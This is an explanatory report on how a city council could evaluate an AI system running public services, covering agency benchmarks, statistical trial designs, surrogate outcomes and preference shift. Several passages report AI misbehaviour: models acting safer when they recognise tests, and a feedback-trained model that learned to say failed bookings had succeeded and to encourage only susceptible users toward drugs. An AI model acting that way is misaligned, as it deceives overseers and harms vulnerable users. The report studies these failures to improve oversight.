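Some newer tests measure behaviour closer to the harms that concern the council. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to shape their own future through deliberate action. It covers six behaviours, with 500 tests of each run on 25 language models.

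One AI model wrote messages from imaginary users and selected the best ones. Another graded the assistants' replies, starting at ten points and deducting some for each fault.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of money | 42.1% |
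| Correct misinformation | Includes one false statement in a detailed paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Asks the AI to be a partner, adviser or friend | 33.0% |

A typical assistant hesitated when asked to make a major decision but still recommended what to do. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but were the worst at avoiding value manipulation, averaging 25.1%.

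The changes between versions should worry a council that plans to test once. Several Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on maintaining social boundaries, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Scores for asking clarifying questions rose, from below 10% for twelve older models to between 62% and 81% for four of the newest at the time. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the scores can't be used to judge what a council could buy today, but they show that an update can remove a behaviour that an earlier test found.

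The meaning of the scores is less clear. The researchers had 468 people assess 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the AI grader's agreement with the average human score was 0.58, while individual people's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. People evidently disagree a lot about what supports agency. Sturgeon and colleagues note that an experienced user may prefer an immediate answer to a clarifying question, and they warn developers against treating the scores as a target.

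Every test also consists of one message and one reply, in English. If a resident asked the city's system whether to sell their home, the system would score well by asking good questions and leaving the decision to them. But if the same resident asks about everything for three years, they may still lose the habit of deciding, and no single reply would show it.

Sturgeon and colleagues recommend simulating longer conversations. The council could go further and simulate residents who use the system for years. But simulated residents react only as the model behind them predicts, so they have the same weakness as the world model in a proof. A simulated patient will mention a strange mole only if something in the simulation makes them notice it.

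The council could test the simulation on a case whose outcome is known. For example, it could simulate the Chinese secondary schools where homework improved and exam results fell after students began using AI, and check whether the simulation produces the same pattern. A match would be encouraging, although a language model trained on text about the study might just repeat its result.

### When the system recognises the test

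All these tests assume that the system behaves the same way during testing as in real use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish testing from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of good behaviour if the system can recognise the test. Suppose one in ten systems would misbehave in real use, that these systems fail the test 95% of the time when they don't recognise it, and that well-behaved systems always pass. If the misbehaving systems never recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance that a system would misbehave from 10% to about 0.6%. If they recognise it nine times in ten and behave well whenever they do, a pass lowers the chance only to 9.1%.

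A system may have learned to be more careful when a question looks like a test, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who trained models further on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, which suggests that knowing about tests can make a model look safer than it is. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly argues that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the particular tests behind companies' alignment scores.

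After the AISI incident, newer models behaved better in similar tests. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested.

More realistic tests are harder for a system to recognise as tests, but they can also do real damage. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was then its standard practice for cybersecurity tests, and this allowed the model to reach real people. AISI has since ended the practice. In the city, it would be safer to replay residents' old requests and record what the system would have done, without letting it book anything. The requests would be real, but nobody would find out how residents would have responded to the new decisions.

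### An outside check

The council may not want to rely on the developer's own account of these tests, and a recent case shows what an outside check can add. In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the risks from the models it had as of 15 July. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low".

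In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) outlines how Google DeepMind might combine its safety methods into such cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which resembles a safety case, argues that the company's models probably lack strong hidden capabilities, that their known misalignment is unlikely to do great harm, and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It adds that safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

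The claim about unnoticed misalignment rests on four kinds of evidence: earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, Anthropic's training of the current models, and tests of those models. Their combined strength depends on whether they share a weakness. If each had an independent 50% chance of missing a problem, all four would miss it one time in 16, but if a model that recognised tests could fool all four at once, they would miss it half the time. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

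Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested.

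Reassurance based on a model's limited abilities has to be renewed for each more capable model, and those limits are hard to measure. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 before its release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from those tests alone. It concluded, partly from trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not run research projects lasting several weeks fully and reliably by itself. This kind of reassurance would be weaker still for the city, because a system in charge of a million people's care can do them serious harm with ordinary abilities and the authority the council has already given it.

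The October review was also limited in scope. It relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact it or block its publication. Anthropic did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions during the company's review.

METR had much more access for a second assessment, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can check much less of the reasoning this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers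 move faster.

A council that hired an evaluator would face the same trade-off, since the developer may share more if it can keep the details private. The council could at least insist on seeing everything itself and on letting the evaluator publish its verdict.

### Good conduct and bad results

Outside checks have so far focused on dramatic failures. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of "rogue deployments" of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary, notes that METR's report excludes ways AI might undermine human control indirectly. That limit was sensible for a pilot study, but the harm a city should fear most would probably be indirect.

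Even a perfect test of the system's conduct could miss irreversible harm. Suppose the council runs three million trial calls before moving check-ups to the telephone. In every call, the system is polite and accurate, asks all the right questions and never detects that it is being tested. The council correctly concludes that harm a listener could recognise during a call occurs in fewer than one call in a million, but the trials can't detect any other harm.

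The system then calls each of the million residents once a year and misses 1,000 cancers that a doctor would have noticed in person. That is one call in 1,000, a thousand times the limit that the trials supported. Both figures are correct, because the trials counted mistakes in the calls, and the missed cancers are discovered about five years later. Counting those cancers requires following the residents after the calls begin and comparing them with people who still see a doctor.

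## How can effects on people be measured over years?

Following residents for years is useful only if the study includes enough of them. Suppose 5.0% of the city's residents would have depression in any given year without the system, and the council wants to know whether the system raises that figure. It randomly assigns one group to use the system and another to keep the old services, then compares how many people in each have depression.

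### How many people it takes

Two groups will always differ slightly by chance. Researchers usually design a study so that it has only a 5% chance of seeming to find an effect when there is none (its significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the size they care about (its power). If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people with depression in the two groups, the number of people in each group must be about

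n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 follows from the choice of 5% and 80%.

If the system raises depression from 5.0% to 5.5%, the council needs about 31,000 people in each group to detect this reliably, which it could manage. If the rise is only to 5.1%, it needs about 750,000 in each, and the city doesn't have 1.5 million people. That smaller rise would still mean 1,000 more people with depression every year. Even if the council split the whole city in half, the smallest rise it could reliably detect would be about 0.12 percentage points, or 1,200 cases a year. A second year of data would help less than doubling the groups, because many of the same people have depression in both years.

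The same number of victims can be much easier to detect when the illness is rare. Suppose doctors in clinics miss 100 early cancers a year across the city, and the telephone check-ups miss 1,100. The difference is again 1,000 people, but the council could detect it with roughly 10,000 residents in each group, because clinics miss so few cancers. The council would still have to wait about five years for the missed cancers to be found.

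Choosing residents one by one is often impractical, because neighbours share nurses, clinics and buses. The council could assign whole districts instead, but people in the same district tend to have similar health for reasons unrelated to the system. This multiplies the required number of people by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of people in each district and ρ is the share of the variation between people that comes from differences between districts. Say the city has 50 districts of 20,000 people and ρ is only 0.001, which would put most districts' depression rates between about 4.3% and 5.7%. The multiplier is then 21. Detecting the larger rise, to 5.5%, would take about 656,000 people in each group instead of 31,000.

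With 25 districts on each side, the council could reliably detect a rise only if it was about 0.6 points or more. Surveying more people in each district would hardly help, because the districts differ from one another. Measuring every district before the system arrives would help more. If the earlier rates predicted 80% of the variation between districts, the smallest detectable rise would drop to about 0.26 points, which is still more than twice the rise that would result in 1,000 extra cases a year.

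### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A council that can't wait ten years for an outcome may be able to measure something sooner that predicts it, called a surrogate outcome. Cancer trials, for example, often record whether tumours shrink because finding out how long patients live takes much longer.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine several early measurements into one prediction of a late outcome. The method needs older records that show how the early measurements relate to the late outcome, and a new experiment that shows how the system changes the early measurements.

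Suppose the council wants to know how the system affects older residents' chance of needing residential care within ten years. In the older records, each extra outing a week goes with a chance 2 percentage points lower, and each extra fall a year with a chance 5 points higher. After a year of the experiment, residents on the system make half an outing fewer each week and have 0.1 fewer falls a year than the comparison group. The predicted effect on their chance of needing care is

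(−0.5 × −2) + (−0.1 × 5) = 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 points

or 500 more people in care for every 100,000. A council that looked only at falls would have concluded that the system was helping.

The prediction is correct on average if three assumptions hold. The experiment must compare similar people, which random assignment ensures. The system must affect the late outcome only through the early measurements (called surrogacy). And the early measurements must predict the late outcome in the same way in the experiment as in the older records.

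The second and third assumptions could easily fail in the city. If residents lose the habit of arranging things for themselves, they may need care sooner, but records of outings and falls would not show it. People in the older records who rarely went out may mostly have been ill, whereas people on the system may stay in because their meals are delivered. Athey and colleagues point out that nobody can test surrogacy with these two sets of data alone, since neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome.

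"The Surrogate Index" tests its method on a job-training programme in California. It sets aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicts them using records from three other sites. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to predict the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors (a measure of uncertainty) 35% smaller than those from waiting the full nine years.

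That is a good result, but the case was favourable because the researchers were predicting employment from earlier employment and the sites ran similar programmes. Athey and colleagues suggest building a "library" of early measurements that have predicted late outcomes across several studies, but the first city to hand its services to an AI system would have no results from earlier cities to draw on.

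Random errors in early measurements generally make the predicted long-term effect too small, as Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026) show in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*. In their simplest model, if the errors vary as much as the thing the council is trying to measure, one measurement recovers half the true effect, four recover 80% and nine recover 90%. A council that relied on one unreliable questionnaire could therefore underestimate a harm by half.

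### When the early measure improves and people die

A treatment can also improve a surrogate while making the real outcome worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. In the best-known case, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, because people with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Its researchers enrolled patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 (3.5%) on a placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Hsiao and Parast (2026) write in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* that the mistake killed thousands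 of people before anyone discovered it.

Doctors may then have applied the trial's result too widely. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended its warning to people with several other heart conditions, although CAST had studied only patients who had recently had heart attacks. Even an excellent trial's finding about one group may not hold for another.

Surrogates sometimes work. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) gives the example of Jardiance, a diabetes drug that US regulators approved because it lowered blood sugar. Two years later, researchers found that it also reduced deaths from heart disease. But aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, cleared plaque from patients' brains without helping the patients.

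A surrogate that worked in earlier studies may fail in a new one, because its relationship to the outcome may change. Hsiao and colleagues therefore simulate many relationships that differ somewhat from the earlier one and count how often the treatment is harmful. The council could use this method to estimate how far residents' lives would have to depart from the older records before a predicted benefit became a harm. It would still have to decide how large a departure was plausible.

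*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) explains how the paradox can arise on an ordinary subscription service, not only with a dangerous drug. A change might greatly increase viewing among people who were never likely to cancel while slightly reducing it among those who were, so that average viewing and cancellations both rise.

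Suppose that satisfaction in the city rises by half a point among 900,000 healthy residents and falls by one point among 100,000 frail ones. Average satisfaction rises by 0.35 points. If the change doesn't affect the healthy residents' risk of depression but raises the frail residents' risk by two percentage points, 2,000 more people have depression each year.

Days in hospital would be a poor surrogate too, because they could fall for years while cancers went unnoticed. The number of cancers that doctors find early would be better. If 2,000 people in a group of 50,000 develop an early sign each year, doctors would make 95 early diagnoses in clinics but only 45 by telephone. The council could see that difference within a year, but it would need a comparison group, because otherwise it could mistake a drop in diagnoses for a drop in cancer.

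### What online platforms have learned

Online platforms constantly face the problem of measuring long-term effects. The large ones run 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) draws on a day that 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities spent comparing what they knew about these effects.

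They largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects often differ in size but rarely in direction. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, an early measurement of the same outcome. For the council, that would mean using depression measured after a few months to predict long-term depression before trying other predictors.

The most systematic evidence comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions based on 14 days of data with results after 63 days. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But always predicting "no effect" would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day results showed no significant effect. The early predictions identified only 65% of the changes that turned out to be beneficial. Of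 the changes they identified as beneficial, 79% were confirmed at 63 days and none had a significant negative effect.

Two months is also a short time. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer of the filters that demote low-quality content, such as clickbait. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more items. After two years, they were less active than other users. A decision based on the first month would have been wrong even by Facebook's own standard.

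Sigerson and colleagues report other reversals that also involve quality. When Facebook sent people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and overtaken the comparison group's. People seem to take time to leave when quality is poor and to return when it improves.

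These outcomes are business measures. Someone who spends less time on Facebook may be better or worse off, and the experiments can't show which. The reversals were also visible because users could leave. Most of the city's residents can't easily get health care elsewhere, so they might keep using a service that was getting worse, and the council would see no drop in use.

There are other reasons not to rely too much on the finding that reversals are rare. Platforms usually stop experiments whose early results look bad, so they know less about how harmful effects develop. Public evidence is scarce, and long experiments tend to cover only the most important changes. Short experiments also over-represent frequent users, but the city might be most worried about residents who rarely contact the system.

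A surrogate can become misleading when someone tries to raise it directly. Suppose that people who visit a site after seven days usually still visit after 60. A team could send everyone a notification on the seventh day, which would increase visits that day without making anyone more likely to stay. The city's system would have the same incentive if the council scored it on a surrogate. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is "no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

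### Effects on people who don't use the system

Even a long experiment can give the wrong answer if the system also affects the comparison group. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) approaches this problem with a distinction from air pollution research. Personal exposure is a person's own use of AI, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure comes from a person's surroundings, whether or not they use AI, as when an algorithm decides how long they wait in an emergency department.

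In the city, a resident who never contacts the system may still wait longer for a nurse because the system has sent the nurse to someone else. Suppose the system raises depression by 0.5 points among its users and, through shared services, by 0.3 points among people kept off it. Comparing the two groups would show a rise of only 0.2 points. Detecting that would take about 200,000 people in each group instead of 31,000. Even then, the council would miss more than half of the harm to users and all of the harm to the people kept off the system.

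Comparing whole districts reduces this problem because fewer people share services across a boundary, and comparing the city with other cities would reduce it further. But a comparison of two cities has a sample size of only two, however many people live in them, and the cities may differ for many other reasons.

Parikh and colleagues also note that AI changes during a study and adapts to each person. If a developer updates the city's system four times a year, a ten-year study covers 40 versions. The council could learn from the study whether handing over its services had harmed residents, but not whether the current version was harming them. Sigerson and colleagues describe the same difficulty on platforms, where long experiments often test a product that engineers keep improving. The council could record every update and test each major one in a short experiment alongside the long study.

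Researchers have little data so far. Parikh and colleagues found no nationally representative survey that linked AI use to health, although 57% of the 1,163 adults in a US survey used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Companies hold detailed records of their users, but these leave out everyone who doesn't use the product, and outside researchers usually can't see them. A council would find it easier to measure effects if its contract gave it the system's records from the start.

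### Four ways to study the city

With a staged rollout, the council would introduce the system in ten randomly chosen districts each year for five years and compare them with the districts still waiting. This is fair because everyone gets the system eventually, and it suits a council that couldn't install it everywhere at once. But the comparison ends when the last districts join, and by then the first have had the system for only four years. It would therefore miss the cancers that take five years to appear, unless the council also counted early diagnoses.

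A long holdout group avoids this by keeping some people on the old services for many years. With 50,000 residents chosen individually, the council could detect a rise in depression of about 0.28 percentage points, or 2,700 extra cases a year among everyone else. About five years after the calls began, the council would start to find 55 missed cancers a year in every 50,000 people on the system, compared with five in the holdout group. If the 50,000 all lived in two or three districts, differences between districts would hide any rise in depression smaller than about one percentage point. The council has to choose between a scattered group, which the system can affect indirectly, and a concentrated one, which gives much less precise results.

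A cohort study follows a large group of people without deciding who uses what. Parikh and colleagues sketch one on chatbots and depression. It would enrol adolescents aged 13 to 17 who had never been diagnosed with depression, track their chatbot use for a year through surveys and phone logs, and record who became depressed. The researchers would adjust for differences in earlier mental health, family income, social media use and friendships.

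The city could follow 100,000 residents like this and compare the half who use the system more with the half who use it less. On paper, this comparison could detect a difference of about 0.4 points. But it would have the same weakness as the Character.AI survey, since people who are becoming depressed may use the system more. A cohort is more useful for tracking how people change, because researchers can test the same residents' strength, memory and ability to manage alone every year. People outside the system should do the testing, since a system that writes health records could also distort them.

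Finally, the council could collect incident reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which people report their own bad experiences with an AI system to an organisation that looks for patterns and acts on them. One model is the US system for reporting vaccine side effects, which compares how often people report a problem with the rate of reports normally expected. Reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025, users complained on social media that an update to ChatGPT had encouraged people to stop taking their medicines, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it.

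Dai and colleagues note that complaints on social media over-represent problems that make good posts. A formal reporting system would pick up more, but people can report only what they notice. No patient could know that a telephone call had caused their cancer to go unnoticed. But a nurse might well report in the first month that nobody was looking at patients' skin any more, which would be an earlier warning than any of the other designs could give.

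Counting reports is much less reliable than reading them. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the count depends on how willing people are to report, how much they use AI and how often it harms them. If residents used the system 60% more and became 25% more likely to report each problem, reports would double without the system becoming any more dangerous.

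Mengesha and colleagues also searched a public database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They found two entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 entries for 2025, covering between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The 2025 range is so high because a few entries each summarised many cases. Databases built from news stories also tend to miss slow, widespread harm, which is the kind the council most needs to find.

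| Design | Smallest rise in yearly depression it could detect | When it could reveal the missed cancers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged rollout, 50 districts | About 0.6 points, or 0.26 with good earlier data | First year, but only through early diagnoses | Comparison ends after four years |
| Holdout group of 50,000 individuals | About 0.28 points | First year through early diagnoses, otherwise after about five years | The system may affect the holdout group too |
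| Cohort of 100,000 | About 0.4 points, if users and non-users are otherwise alike | After about five years, if some residents still see doctors | Illness may cause heavier use |
| Incident reports | Can't measure a rate | Within weeks if staff notice the missing skin checks, otherwise perhaps never | People report only what they recognise |

None of these designs could detect a rise of 0.1 points in yearly depression. The council would do best to combine them, starting with a staged rollout that never reaches a randomly chosen 5% of residents in each district. It could closely follow some residents from both groups as a cohort and take reports from everyone. This would cost more than any single study, but the designs have different weaknesses, so a harm that one missed might show up in another.

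### Is it fair to keep people off the system?

A holdout group may deny people something useful, but the council doesn't know beforehand whether the system will lower or raise depression. That uncertainty is the usual ethical justification for a randomised trial. If the system lowers the yearly rate of depression by 0.28 percentage points, keeping 50,000 people off it leads to about 140 more cases a year among them. If it raises the rate by the same amount, the other 950,000 residents have about 2,700 more cases a year, and nobody would find out without the holdout group.

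CAST shows that giving patients a placebo can seem to deny them a benefit when it actually spares them harm. Anyone who trusted the surrogate measure, suppression of irregular heartbeats, would have thought it cruel to give half the patients a placebo. Yet about 36 more of those patients would have died within the same ten months if their death rate had matched that of the patients who got the drugs.

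That argument weakens as evidence of benefit grows. Researchers normally end a trial early once the treatment is clearly better or worse, as they did with these two drugs in CAST. But early success is a bad reason to stop when harm is slow to appear. If the council gave everyone the telephone check-ups after a promising first year, it would lose its comparison group four years before the missed cancers appeared.

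The council should therefore decide in advance which results would end the holdout. A large fall in deaths should count, because death is the outcome itself, but a rise in satisfaction should not. People in the holdout group must get the full old service, with its nurses and clinics properly funded, because neglect would harm them and make the system look better than it is. Anyone whose doctor thinks they urgently need the system should be able to join it. Researchers can still count that person in the holdout group, which slightly understates the system's effect but keeps the groups comparable.

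Running two services is expensive. Sigerson and colleagues say platforms run few long experiments partly because such experiments are expensive to maintain and withhold improvements from some users. But the city needs nurses and clinics as a fallback, and serving the holdout group would also keep them in use.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act already requires some monitoring after release, though much less than this. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Article 72 requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform in use, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and an accompanying code of practice adds monitoring duties for those models.

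The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Most of its rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them to December 2027 or later. A system that decides who gets public health services would probably count as high-risk, so the date matters to any European city that plans to buy one.

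Other places require less. California's law on frontier AI and a New York law that takes effect in 2027 apply to only a few large developers and to catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that requires AI incidents to be reported.

Voluntary monitoring is also patchy. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a finding that only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for monitoring after release.

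The European rules would probably catch a sudden failure, such as a system cancelling dialysis appointments, because somebody could report the incident. They are less suited to catching slow harm. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither Article 72 nor the code of practice specifies how providers should analyse the data they collect. A provider could therefore gather years of records on the city's residents without ever comparing them with people the system did not manage.

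## What if the system changes the people and records that judge it?

Even if the council follows residents for years and keeps a holdout group, it still relies largely on what residents say about their lives and on the city's records. The system talks to residents every day and writes many of those records, so it can raise its scores by changing how people judge it, or what the council reads, without improving anyone's life.

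### Two plans

Suppose residents rate their lives at 6 out of 10 on average. Plan A adds nurses and transport, which raises the average to 7 by residents' present standards. Plan B cuts both, which lowers it to 5 by the same standards. Under plan B, though, the system also spends years telling residents that a quiet life at home is the best anyone can hope for, and they end up reporting 9. This is a preference shift, a change the system causes in what people want or approve of.

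A council that decides by reported satisfaction chooses plan B, by 9 to 7. Whether residents living under plan B would agree depends on how their standards have changed.

| | Present standards | Plan B's standards, if residents have only lowered the bar | Plan B's standards, if residents now want different things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 6 | 9.5 | 5 |
| Plan A | 7 | 10 | 4 |
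| Plan B | 5 | 9 | 9 |

If residents have only become easier to satisfy, they give every life a higher mark but still prefer plan A. The council's only mistake is to compare marks given on different scales. If residents have come to dislike going out, their earlier and later standards really conflict.

Judging by present standards selects plan A either way, but it also rules out changes in what people value that come from learning, such as the new tastes pupils acquire at school. Suppose that under plan B the system had instead introduced residents to choirs and gardening, and they had come to care less about prompt appointments. The numbers could be identical, yet many people would now favour plan B.

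Judging by later standards allows for people learning, but it also lets the system shape the people who judge it. Once what residents want has changed, plan B wins by 9 to 4. Averaging the earlier and later marks doesn't solve this, because plan B still wins by 7 to 5.5.

The council could instead require a plan to be at least as good as leaving things alone by both sets of standards. Plan A passes if residents would only lower their standards under plan B. If they would want different things under plan B, neither plan passes. Plan A then fails because of opinions that residents would hold only if the council chose plan B.

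### How far standards move

Health researchers have studied changes like these for decades under the name "response shift". *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who rates their back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers the much worse pain of a kidney stone. Afterwards they rate the same back pain at 3. People's priorities can change too. After a crash that permanently limits someone's movement, friendships may matter more to their quality of life than physical ability.

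*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviews 150 studies that looked for response shift. Of these, 130 found some, but it appeared in only 16% of the 4,868 effects they tested. When people changed how they used the scale, the typical change was 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations.

That is about three times the link between Character.AI use and lower well-being. If residents' well-being fell by 0.2 standard deviations while lower expectations raised their answers by 0.25, a survey would show a slight improvement. The review covers patients' reports about their health, so it doesn't show how much an AI system would change a whole city's standards.

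The council could check whether residents have lowered their standards by asking them every year to rate the life of the same invented person, say someone with a weak heart who leaves home once a week. If the average rating rises from 5 to 7, residents' standards have probably fallen, because the life they are rating is the same. The council could also ask people to rate last year again by today's standards, but this relies on memory, and someone who expects to have improved may remember the past as worse than it was.

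### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examine this problem mathematically. Models of AI decisions usually include the state of the world, s, and the system's action, a, and score the result with one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's "cognitive state", which covers everything that affects their judgement, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action can change both the world and the person, with probability

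T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

where s′ and θ′ are the next state of the world and of the person. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can be good by one and bad by another. Over H steps the system maximises the expected value of

Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

and somebody has to decide which θ to use at each step. Designers who ignore the question still answer it, because their training method uses the judgements of particular people at particular times.

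In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see any. If he sees one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see them all the time. If the system scores each exposure by what Bob wants at that moment, the first loses 100 points and each later one gains 100, so the total is positive from the third exposure on. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks optimize roughly this objective.

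They also prove that in a simplified world where one action changes a person permanently, such a system will always choose to change them if this raises their average satisfaction and the system plans far enough ahead. Suppose residents would rate their satisfaction at 7 every year under plan A. Plan B would annoy them at first, so they would report 4 for two years and 9 every year after that. Plan A has the higher total over four years, 28 to 26, but plan B has the higher total over six, 44 to 42. A longer scoring period helps to reveal slow harm, but it also gives the system more time to raise its score by changing people.

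A short period isn't safe either. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces trust later, so a system that doesn't count later effects is the most likely to use it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Standards that count | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standards at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Their standards at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
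| Initial reward | Their standards at the start | Can trap people in old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The standards they would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on those standards, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Their standards at each moment, but the system must not alter how these develop | Often allows only inaction |
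| Myopic reward | Their current standards, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable and still allows clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | Designers must know which set is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have must rate the system at least as highly as inaction | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD also requires that the system not choose a plan when another permitted plan is better by one set of standards and no worse by any other. The usual method of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

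A system that uses the initial reward ignores people's later preferences, but it can still change them as a side effect of giving people what they first wanted. This failure is the most surprising because the system might seem to have no reason to change preferences it ignores. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, someone's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes them unhappy. A system that serves this ambition pushes them into poetry, and they come to hate being a poet.

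Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives they examined either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their small, invented cases are enough to show that none of the eight is right everywhere, but not that all would fail in a particular city or that nobody could devise a ninth. The cases also assume that designers know every preference a person could develop, which makes the problem easier than it is for real systems.

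The model can't directly express a person's wish about their own future wishes, such as "don't let me get used to staying in". This limitation matters especially for the city, where a resident could tell the council this and it would be valuable evidence. ParetoUD would be useful as a warning, even if it is too strict as a goal. If it permits only inaction, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

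### Learning whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to influence its judges. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. They repeatedly had it talk to simulated users, had other AI models rate its answers as those users might, and trained it on the ratings.

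In one task, which closely resembles the work of the city's system, a user asks the assistant to book something, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give poor ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. If the city's system falsely told a resident that their transport was booked, the resident would be satisfied until the day of the appointment.

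In another task, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and some rated the assistant highly for encouraging it. When the researchers made only 2% of users susceptible in this way, the assistant learned to encourage them while giving the others appropriate advice. The researchers had included clues to each user's character, but the assistant still targeted the susceptible users when the clues didn't identify them as gullible. In the city, 2% would be 20,000 people, and what happened to them would barely change average satisfaction.

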